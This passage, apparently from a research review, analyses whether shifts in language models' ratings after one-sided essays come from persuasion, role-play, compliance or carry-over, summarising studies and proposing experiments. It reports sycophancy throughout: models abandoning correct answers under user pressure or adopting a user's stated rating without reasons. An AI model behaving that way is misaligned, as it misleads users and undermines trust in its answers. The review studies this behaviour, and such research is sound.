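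The conclusion fits GPT-4o less well. It adopted the planted rating in 81 percent of trials with both phrases, 24 percent with "your" alone, 13 percent with "Note that" alone, and 11 percent with neither. Only 31 of the trials with both phrases came from GPT-4o, compared with 120 from each of the other models, so the pooled test understates the effect of "Note that" on GPT-4o. Together, the phrases may suggest that the user expects a consistent answer. Part of GPT-4o's apparent tendency to stay consistent with itself could then be an attempt to give the user what they want.

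Wang and Koch then took the trials in which a model had adopted a planted rating and added an argument for the model's original favourite. The planted rating still prevailed in 26 percent of these trials for GPT-4o, 27 percent for GPT-5.4, 47 percent for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 86 percent for Qwen-2.5. At this stage the attribution no longer mattered. GPT-4o's rates for the three sources were within a point of each other, near 24 percent.

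Wang and Koch think a model defends a planted rating because the model committed to that rating one round earlier. But they presented the counterargument in a separate call that repeated the dilemma and the planted line and left out the model's previous reply. The second call had the same text whether or not the model had adopted the rating in the first round, so adopting it can't have affected the model's response in the second. The planted ratings that survived were probably ones the model found more acceptable to begin with. To test for commitment, a researcher would have to keep the model's reply in the context window and compare the results with those from the same call without it.

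The planted number in this experiment also differs from an assigned essay. The models' only evidence that they had given the answer was the user's statement, and the extra line contained no arguments. An essay contains 600 words of argument, and the request for it explains why the model took that side. A mark of authorship can clearly have a large effect on GPT-4o, but the effect on its ratings of Putin might be much smaller.

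### When a model cannot see its own answer

Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025), in *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change of Mind*, used answers the models had actually given. They asked Gemma 3 12B which of two numbers was the latitude of a city. In the next turn, they gave Gemma advice attributed to another model and asked for a final answer, with Gemma's first answer either left visible in its own turn or replaced by "xx". The researchers invented the adviser, so they could choose its recommendation and its stated accuracy.

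Gemma changed its answer in 32.5 percent of cases when its first answer was hidden and in 13.1 percent when it was visible. When the advice contradicted the first answer, the rates were 85.0 percent with the answer hidden and 39.2 percent with it visible. When the researchers blanked out the advice, Gemma never changed a visible answer. GPT-4o and o1-preview also changed their answers less often when those answers were visible.

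The researchers also measured confidence, using Gemma's answer probabilities. When both the first answer and the advice were hidden, the average difference from its earlier confidence in the option it had first chosen was 0.001 on a scale from 0 to 1. When only the advice was hidden, its confidence was 0.21 higher, although Gemma had learned nothing new about the city. The increase therefore came from seeing the answer, not from having once given it, as the identical-text argument predicts. Researchers can't hide a first answer from people in this way, because people would remember it.

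Gemma might have copied its earlier answer without working out the answer again. To check this, Kumaran and colleagues used a much easier task, deciding which of two numbers was even, and sometimes put the wrong answer into the model's turn. The model changed the visible answer in 74.5 percent of the trials with a wrong answer, compared with 8.8 percent when the visible answer was its own and correct, so it was not just copying. It still kept the wrong answer about a quarter of the time on a task it could do perfectly, though the fictitious advice may account for some of that.

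Hiding an answer removes both which option the model chose and the fact that the model chose it. Comparing visible and hidden answers therefore can't separate the influence of the information from that of authorship. That would require showing the same answer under someone else's name.

The results also suggest that a first rating left in the context window could keep a later rating close to it, so an essay written between the two would seem to have less influence than it would have had without the first rating.

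### Varying the turn, the label and the request

To isolate the effect of authorship, a researcher could use the same set of pro-Putin, anti-Putin and control essays in every condition, changing one feature at a time. This requires an API or a downloadable model that accepts text in the assistant's turn even if the model didn't write it.

| What changes | What stays the same | What a difference in the shift would suggest |
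|---|---|---|
| The essay moves from the assistant's turn to the user's | Essay, label and request | The marker of who is speaking matters |
| The handover message says "the essay you wrote" or "the essay another AI wrote" | Essay, turn and request | The claim about authorship matters |
| The request offers a choice or gives an order | Essay, turn and label | The request matters even when it does not affect the essay |
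| An essay written after a choice replaces one written after an order | Turn, label and request | GPT-4o writes different essays when it has a choice |
| An essay by another model replaces the tested model's own | Turn, label, request and side | Familiar style or other details of the text matter |

Some combinations are contradictory, such as an essay in the assistant's turn that the user attributes to another AI. These are worth including because they show whether the turn or the attribution has more influence. When the essay moves to the user's turn, the researcher should also keep the request for it in the context, for example by having the user paste a whole exchange with another AI. Otherwise, moving the essay would also remove the request.

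The most informative result would be how the request and the apparent author work together. Let S(r, a) be the gap between the average ratings after pro-Putin and anti-Putin essays, for request r and apparent author a. Then calculate

T = [S(choice, own) − S(command, own)] − [S(choice, other) − S(command, other)].

If choice increases the shift only because "I insist" makes the model more cautious, T should be near zero, since the pasted exchange contains the same words. If the model gives special weight to what it has apparently chosen to say itself, T should be positive, and Lehr and colleagues could fairly describe that as behaviour organised around a self. But a predictor that uses the assistant's free statements to predict what the assistant will say next would also produce a positive T. The experiment could therefore rule out explanations in which authorship plays no role, but it couldn't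 show which of these two explanations is correct.

The experiment would not need to be large. In the 2024 data, S was 0.563 higher with a choice (2.322) than under command (1.759). If that difference disappeared for essays by another AI, T would be 0.563. With the same standard deviations, the researcher would need about 60 conversations in each of eight groups for an 80 percent chance of detecting it. The total of 480 is about half as many as in the original study. If the difference only halved, the researcher would need about 240 per group. Using the same essays in every condition should reduce these numbers, because differences between essays would partly cancel out. On a downloadable model, the researcher could read the answer probabilities and calculate T for each set of matched essays without sampling any ratings.

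## Whether the shift is persuasion, role-play or compliance

A pro-Putin essay contains arguments, is written in an admirer's voice, fulfils a user's request and uses many favourable words. Any of these features could raise GPT-4o's next rating of Putin, and each would explain the in-context shift differently.

### Four explanations and their predictions

If the cause is *persuasion*, the rating changes because of the content of the arguments, so an essay with strong arguments should move it more than an equally long and equally warm essay with weak ones.

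If the cause is *role-play*, the model keeps answering as the essay's author would. The quality of the arguments should matter little, as long as the author sounds like a supporter of Putin. Answers on topics the essay never mentions, such as economic sanctions, should also shift if a supporter would typically have views on them.

If the cause is *compliance*, the model gives the rating the user seems to want. A user who says they can't stand Putin but need a favourable essay for a collection should then get a lower rating than a user who says they admire him.

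The last possibility is *carry-over*, in which favourable words make further favourable words more likely, whatever the subject. If this explains the shift, a glowing hotel review should also raise the model's rating of Putin.

| Change to the experiment | Persuasion | Role-play | Compliance | Carry-over |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak arguments replace strong ones, in the same tone | Smaller shift | Little change | Little change | Little change |
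| The user marks the essay as a writing exercise that is now over | Little change | Smaller shift | Smaller shift | Little change |
| The user states the opposite view to the essay's | Little change | Little change | Smaller or reversed shift | Little change |
| The essay praises something unrelated | No shift | Little or no shift | No shift | The shift remains |

More than one explanation can be true at once, so a researcher should estimate how much each contributes. Suppose the essay adds e points to the rating, the user's stated view adds or subtracts u points, and the two effects add up. The shift is then e + u when the user agrees with the essay and e − u when the user disagrees. If these shifts were 0.8 and 0.4 points, e would be 0.6 and u would be 0.2, so most of the shift would not depend on the user's opinion.

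Nobody seems to have run the exercise test in full. The Putin experiment came close, because its cover story presented the essay as study material and the rating questions as an unrelated task. The ratings still changed. A stricter version would tell the model that the essay was practice in one-sided writing and need not reflect anyone's opinion.

### Whether an essay can persuade its own author

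Persuasion seems an odd explanation when the model wrote the arguments itself. GPT-4o did not look anything up, so whatever the essay said about Putin came from its weights, and the request determined which side the essay took. An ideal reasoner who was already considering all the relevant facts would learn nothing about Putin from such an essay and would not change the rating.

A language model does not use everything stored in its weights each time it answers. Writing out the steps often lets a model solve a mathematical problem that it would get wrong if it had to answer at once. The steps add no outside information, but they put intermediate results where the model can use them. An essay could likewise put considerations about Putin where the model can use them. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model normally draws on three favourable and three unfavourable considerations when it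 rates him. If an essay adds three more favourable ones that the model already knew, the favourable share rises from half to two thirds.

In 1965, the psychologists Irving Janis and J. Barnard Gilmore proposed a similar account for people. They suggested that someone who has to argue for a position searches memory for points in its favour and neglects the objections, a process they called *biased scanning*. The favourable points are then easier to recall when that person is asked for an opinion. This account competes with cognitive dissonance as an explanation of the human results because it doesn't require the writer to feel uncomfortable about having written the essay. Janis and Gilmore found more attitude change when students wrote for a public-spirited sponsor than for a commercial one. They thought a suspect sponsor would prompt thoughts that interfered with the search.

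The account also applies to a model, with one change. A person may be affected by composing the arguments as well as by having them, but a model is affected only by the resulting text. The arguments are more available to the model because they are in its context window.

A researcher could test this by having the model list the best points for and against Putin after the essay and before the rating. If the essay worked by making one side more available, the list should reduce the shift but have little effect on the control ratings. It would also help to check the essay's facts, because a model may invent a flattering statistic while writing and so add information that was not in its weights.

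### Debating, persuading, reading and researching

Geng and colleagues compared four ways of filling a context window, which differ in who supplies the arguments and whether anyone is trying to change the model's answer.

In the *debate* task, two models from different companies discussed how best to answer a question they disagreed on, each defending its own view. In the *persuasion* task, one model spent ten rounds trying to change the other's answer with an assigned technique. Both tasks used 30 moral dilemmas and 30 safety questions, where one model was willing to help the user and the other refused. In the *reading* task, a model received up to 80,000 words from a political text and summarised the parts that best captured its spirit. In the *research* task, it searched the web for material about a political text and wrote a report. The reading and research tasks used 51 political survey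 questions.

The researchers asked the models for their views and also gave them practical tasks in which each available tool or action implied a side. GPT-5-mini judged which side a model's actions implied. The table shows the percentage of stated views and the percentage of actions that changed.

| Task | GPT-5: views | GPT-5: actions | Claude Sonnet 4: views | Claude Sonnet 4: actions | Grok 4: views | Grok 4: actions |
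|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Debate | 54.7% | 40.6% | 24.9% | 40.0% | Not tested | Not tested |
| Persuasion with facts | 72.7% | 43.3% | 27.2% | 37.8% | Not tested | Not tested |
| Reading | 13.5% | 10.1% | 18.4% | 17.8% | 27.2% | 23.3% |
| Research | 1.7% | 9.9% | 10.6% | 14.9% | 10.8% | 24.7% |

These figures include random changes of answer, which inflate the debate and persuasion rows most because of how the researchers chose the questions. Debate and reading were also tested with different questions, so it isn't safe to conclude that debate is four times as powerful. Comparing models within a row is somewhat safer. GPT-5 changed its views far more often than Claude Sonnet 4 under persuasion but less often after reading, so neither model is consistently more persuadable.

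Two of the explanations, that a model mainly continues its own role or its own wording, do not fit the debate result well. Each model had written several rounds of argument for its own side, so under either explanation it should have kept its original answer, but GPT-5 gave the other answer more than half the time. Random variation may explain some of these changes. The instructions may explain more, since two parties discussing how best to respond to a user might be expected to reach agreement. The opponent's arguments are an obvious possible cause of the rest.

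If the content of the arguments matters, some kinds of argument should work better than others. The persuading model used facts, moral values, social norms, stories meant to arouse empathy, or the opinions of respected people. GPT-5 changed between 60.8 and 72.7 percent of its stated views depending on the technique, most often after facts. On the 0-to-100 scale, however, appeals to values moved it most (35.6 points, compared with 29.4 for facts). Claude Sonnet 4 changed most after appeals to empathy (29.3 percent) and least after the opinions of respected people (15.1 percent). Neither model's actions varied much with the technique. So the kind of argument made some difference to what the models said, but no technique was consistently best.

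The models' actions are useful evidence about compliance because nobody was asking for an opinion when the models acted. A model that shifted its rating only to please the person asking would have less reason to pick a different tool. The changes in actions suggest that the effect often extends beyond stated views, although a model could also choose its tools to suit the user. In the research task, GPT-5 changed 9.9 percent of its actions and only 1.7 percent of its views. Something that its answers did not show may have affected its actions, or its actions may be more variable to begin with.

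### Hiding the relevant sentences

Geng and colleagues also tried to remove the arguments from a text. For each of 10 political questions, they used a semantic similarity measure to find the 10, 50, 100 or 200 sentences closest to the question, and replaced them with a redaction marker. They did this for three conservative and three progressive texts, with Grok 4 and DeepSeek-V3.1.

Grok 4 changed 90.0 percent of its answers after reading the complete conservative texts. With 10, 50, 100 and 200 sentences hidden, it changed 86.7, 83.3, 90.0 and 90.0 percent. DeepSeek-V3.1's rate for the same texts fell from 16.7 to 6.7 percent with 200 sentences hidden, but its rate for the progressive texts rose from 10.0 to 27.8 percent. Geng and colleagues conclude that the shifts come more from a text's broader framing than from specific information about the topic.

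The test is too small to settle this. Three texts and 10 questions make 30 answers, so each answer counts for 3.3 percentage points. Grok 4's four results with hidden sentences differ by only two answers. An 80,000-word text has roughly 4,000 sentences, so hiding 200 left about 95 percent of it in place. A book that argues for a smaller state on every page gives a reader plenty of reasons to oppose a new regulation, even without the sentences that mention regulation.

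In the second half of the test, Grok 4 read only the selected sentences from the conservative texts and still changed between 76.7 and 90.0 percent of its answers. These sentences were therefore nearly enough to produce the whole shift, even though they were not necessary for it. We would expect this if the texts repeated similar points. The masking test makes it unlikely that a few key passages persuade the model, but it does not show whether the rest of the book persuades it through general principles or leads it to answer as the author would.

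An assigned essay suits this test much better because it has only about 30 sentences. A researcher could replace every reason in it with praise of the same length that gives no reason, such as "Few leaders of his generation can compare". If the attitude shift still occurred, it would be hard to defend persuasion as the explanation.

### Positions near and far

In the first of their three studies, Wang and Koch gave eight models a single argument at a time. They reminded each model of its actual rating of a moral dilemma and added an argument for a specific rating on the other side of the seven-point scale. They then measured how far the model's average answer moved toward that rating, as a fraction of the original distance.

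| Model | Position 1 or 2 points away | Position 4 to 6 points away |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 31% | 7% |
| GPT-5.4 | 47% | 13% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 43% | 24% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 46% | 12% |
| Qwen-3.7-Max | 50% | 21% |
| Phi-4 | 43% | 20% |
| Qwen-2.5 | 40% | 38% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 4% | 28% |

Six of the models moved a much smaller share of the way toward remote positions than toward closer ones, though for Qwen-3.7-Max the difference could be due to chance. Wang and Koch compare this to the human *latitude of acceptance*, the range of opinions around their own that a person will consider. To check whether the arguments for remote positions were worse, they had Claude Sonnet 4.5 rate all 546 of them for persuasiveness and clarity. Adjusting for these ratings and other features of the text changed the estimated effect of distance by at most 19 percent.

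However, if a model moves by the same number of points each time, it automatically covers a smaller share of the distance to a more remote position. Multiplying the shares by the average distances roughly gives the movement in points. Qwen-3.7-Max moved about one point toward near and remote positions alike, and GPT-5.4-mini moved somewhat further toward the remote ones. Only GPT-4o clearly moved less toward remote positions, by about 0.3 points compared with 0.6 for near ones. Most of the models therefore seem to make a limited concession to an argument, however far its position is from their own.

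Such limited concessions don't look like plain compliance. A model that simply gave the user the recommended rating would have moved further when that rating was further away, but Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave almost no probability to the exact recommended rating when it was four or more points away. The concessions don't look like full role-play either, since a model that fully took on the speaker's role would also have given the speaker's rating.

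The pro-Putin essays fit this pattern. Claude 3.5 placed their authors about 2.6 points above GPT-4o's control rating, and GPT-4o's rating moved about 30 percent of that distance. This is close to its 31 percent for nearby moral positions, but the subjects differ, so the similarity may be a coincidence.

The pattern disappeared on factual questions. Wang and Koch used 17 questions that four of the models reliably answered correctly, and distance had no significant effect for three of those models. Qwen-3.7-Max did not move toward the suggested ratings, while GPT-5.4-mini showed an irregular effect. Seventeen easy questions are weak evidence that models treat facts and values differently, but they are a reason for caution about applying results on factual errors directly to ratings of a politician.

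### Strong and weak arguers

The most direct test of persuasion is to vary the quality of the arguments. In *Measuring Opinion Bias and Sycophancy via LLM-based Persuasion*, Nogueira, Bonás and colleagues (2026) had a language model play a user who argued with 13 assistants over five turns. The user argued for each side in separate conversations on 38 topics, including abortion, vaccines and economic policy, all in Brazilian Portuguese. The median assistant ended up on the user's side both times for 79 percent of topics. Individual rates included 95 percent for Llama 4 Maverick, 76 percent for GPT-5.4, 37 percent for Claude Opus 4.6 and 8 percent for Claude Haiku 4.5.

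Either persuasion or compliance would produce this result, since the user both holds the opinion and argues for it. To separate them, Nogueira and colleagues chose 200 cases in which an assistant had taken a side when talking to a neutral user, and had three models of different ability argue for the other side. Claude Opus 4.6 changed the assistant's position in 71.0 percent of these cases, Claude Haiku 4.5 in 59.3 percent and the small Brazilian model Sabiazinho-4 in 58.6 percent. In 110 conversations where the assistant had been neutral, the rates were 83.6, 80.9 and 77.3 percent.

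Better arguers therefore changed more positions. The 12-point gap between the strongest and weakest is unlikely to be chance, though the 6-point gap for neutral assistants could easily be. Nogueira and colleagues conclude that ability matters mainly when there is a position to overcome, but the two gaps are too similar to show that. The weakest arguer still succeeded more than half the time, which could reflect compliance or could mean that even a small model argues well enough to persuade.

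Court cases can be used to test persuasion without involving a user's opinion. In *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models*, Suttle and Lillis (2026) gave 20 model set-ups 15 appeal cases on which the real judges had disagreed. Each model read one argument for each party, written by two different models, and decided who should win. The researchers assigned the writers to the parties at random, so the merits of the cases could not favour either writer on average. If the judging models had ignored the arguments, each writer would have won half the time. The stronger writers typically won between 58 and about 70 percent of the time, and the strongest beat the weakest in 63 to over 90 percent of cases, depending on the judging model.

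Neither compliance nor carry-over explains the stronger writers' advantage well, because no user took a side and both arguments were one-sided. But stronger writers may have better reasons or just better prose. In half the trials, the writers had a summary of the arguments from the real case, which should have helped the weaker ones find the best points, yet the advantage hardly changed for most of the judging models. Presentation therefore probably accounts for a good part of it, and "persuasion" in models does not imply that they respond only to good reasons.

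Researchers who want weak and strong essays about Putin will also have to decide who judges the essays' strength. *Do LLMs Change Their Minds Like Humans?* (2026) asked eight models whether real online replies would change the view in the original post, and found only slight agreement with human judgements. An argument that people find weak may work well on a model, so a test on models should not rely on human ratings alone to measure strength.

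### Favourable text on another subject

Cisneros-Velarde (2026), in *Can One-sided Arguments Lead to Response Change in Large Language Models?*, ran a test close to the one needed for carry-over. He wrote 30 disputed historical, political and religious questions, with three to seven short arguments for one side of each. He then compared how five models answered when given no arguments, the matching arguments, or arguments from another question.

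Without arguments, Llama 3.3 70B answered "I agree" most of the time on one of the 30 questions. With a paragraph of arguments that matched the question, it did so on 14. When the arguments came from another question of the same kind, the number fell back to one. The model was evidently responding to the content of the arguments. In a few conditions with the two smallest models, Mistral 7B and Gemma 3 4B, arguments from a similar question worked just as well as matching ones, so carry-over or a general habit of agreeing may matter more there.

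Another version presented the arguments as a dialogue in which the model had supposedly answered "YES" to each. If carry-over were at work, a run of yeses should make another yes more likely. For the largest model, gpt-oss-120b, the share of questions answered mostly "YES" rose by only 3 percentage points with the dialogue, but by 47 with the same arguments in a plain paragraph. When "I agree" replaced "YES", the dialogue had a larger effect than the paragraph (53 points against 37). Repeating a word therefore has no reliable effect of its own. The more personal "I agree" may work through role-play, by presenting the model as someone who has already accepted the case.

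### Agreeing with the user or using the user's information

*Sycophancy* is a model's tendency to side with the user more than the evidence justifies. Many researchers attribute it to training that rewards answers people like, so compliance is a natural explanation for any shift toward a user's apparent view. Two 2026 papers try to separate sycophancy from the ordinary use of new information.

In *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026) tested two versions of OpenAI's GPT-5.6, called Luna and Terra, along with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 and Claude Opus 5. They took multiple-choice questions that a model answered correctly and added a claim that a particular wrong option was right. The models adopted the wrong option more often when the claim came from an apparently credible outside source than when it was presented as the user's belief. They also followed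 a source more often if the prompt gave it a better record of accuracy. If the user and a reliable source backed different wrong answers, models that changed their answer mostly sided with the source. The user did have some special influence, since an unsupported claim swayed the models more when it came from the user than from a neutral third party.

The researchers then varied who would see the answer. They told the model in one condition that the user would read it and could reply, and in the other that only an independent grader would read it. The user's false claim had about the same effect in both. This is good evidence that the model wasn't deliberately seeking the user's approval, but training could also produce a habit of agreeing that persists even when the user won't see the answer. The researchers also told the model in both conditions that only accuracy counted, which may have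 discouraged flattery.

*Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating* (Ma, Zou and colleagues, 2026) tested four small models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. It measured how often a model abandoned a correct answer when the user merely suggested a wrong one and asked "Are you sure?", and how often it corrected a wrong answer after reading relevant evidence. Llama 3.1 8B abandoned its correct answer 70.5 percent of the time, but Qwen3 8B did so only 17.1 percent of the time. When the researchers presented the evidence as the user's own opinion instead of a reference note, all four models made fewer corrections, whereas compliance would predict more. So these small models often yield to pressure, but they also give evidence more weight when it comes from a reference note than when it comes from the user.

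It is hard to make a model less likely to yield to pressure without also making it less likely to accept valid corrections. After Ma and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B to resist pressure on a set of fact-checking questions, it yielded 32.9 percentage points less often, but it also used a reference note to correct mistakes 53.7 points less often. Training it on both goals together avoided this loss, though the same approach worked less well on some other models and subjects. Shapira and colleagues found a similar link in the newer models. Claude Opus 5 followed the user in 21 percent of cases and a reliable source in 27 percent, while Claude Sonnet 5 followed the user in 78 percent and the source in 98 percent.

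The researchers also set to zero 1,000 weights that supported agreement with a mistaken user in two small models. This made the models less responsive to reliable sources as well, but hardly changed their general abilities. When the researchers selected the weights again using only examples with reliable sources, about a third of the 1,000 were the same. Persuasion and compliance may therefore be partly the same process in a model, even though they should lead to different behavior.

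These are all factual questions, and Shapira and colleagues found no consistent sign that the same weights support flattery about a user's work or moral views. Wang and Koch provide some evidence on moral questions. They instructed models to consider a particular rating without giving a supporting argument, and GPT-5.4 adopted it in 85 percent of trials. When they said only that some people found the rating reasonable, GPT-5.4 adopted it in 7 percent. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, the rates were 54 and 6 percent. A direct instruction can evidently have a large effect on current models' answers without any reasons, which is compliance in the ordinary sense even if it has nothing to do with approval.

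### Role-play and the human pattern

Role-play can reproduce the results of dissonance experiments if the character is given the right reasoning steps. In *Stabilising Generative Models of Attitude Change*, Matyas, Cunningham and colleagues (2026) had Gemma 2 play participants in a simulation of Festinger and Carlsmith's boring-task experiment. Some characters followed a series of reasoning steps based on a psychological theory. For example, some were instructed to look for conflicts among their beliefs, attitudes and behaviour, and to resolve any that caused discomfort. The characters with reasoning steps showed the classic attitude change, while those without them showed none in any condition.

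The researchers adjusted the simulations by hand until the expected effects appeared reliably, so the successes show what a model can act out rather than what it does unprompted. The failure of the plain characters is more informative, because it shows that Gemma 2 did not spontaneously behave like a student in a dissonance experiment, although its training data presumably described many such experiments. Gemma 2 is smaller than GPT-4o, and it told a lie within a story instead of writing a 600-word essay, so the result does not carry over directly to the Putin study.

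### Which explanations survive, and for which models

Carry-over of favourable wording is a poor explanation of GPT-4o's shift, because it should have raised all four ratings by similar amounts. Instead, a pro-Putin essay greatly raised the rating of his effect on Russia and barely changed the rating of his vision. Compliance probably contributed, because the request revealed which essay the user wanted. But it is unlikely to be the main cause, since GPT-4o shifted less when the user insisted on an essay than when the user politely offered a choice.

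Persuasion and role-play both remain plausible explanations for GPT-4o's shift. Role-play has more direct support, because the model readily adopted a rating without any arguments when the prompt presented it as the model's own earlier answer. But the partial shift toward the essay's position is also consistent with persuasion, if the model gives limited weight to one-sided arguments. Comparing strong and weak essays would best distinguish the two explanations, though the experiment would now have to use a different model.

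The case for persuasion is stronger for newer large models. They respond to an advocate's skill when no user has taken a side, and to a source's reliability when the user disagrees with the source. They are also less likely than GPT-4o to stick to an earlier answer attributed to them, so role-play based on their own past statements is less likely to be the main cause of the shift. Compliance varies so much between models that it needs to be tested separately in each one. Claude Haiku 4.5 rarely ended up on the side the user argued for, while Llama 4 Maverick nearly always did.

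All four explanations remain possible for small models. Many small models change their answers when asked only "Are you sure?", and some answer "I agree" after arguments about a different question. Small downloadable models are the cheapest to use in essay experiments and the easiest to probe, but a shift in their ratings may have a different cause from a similar shift in a larger model.
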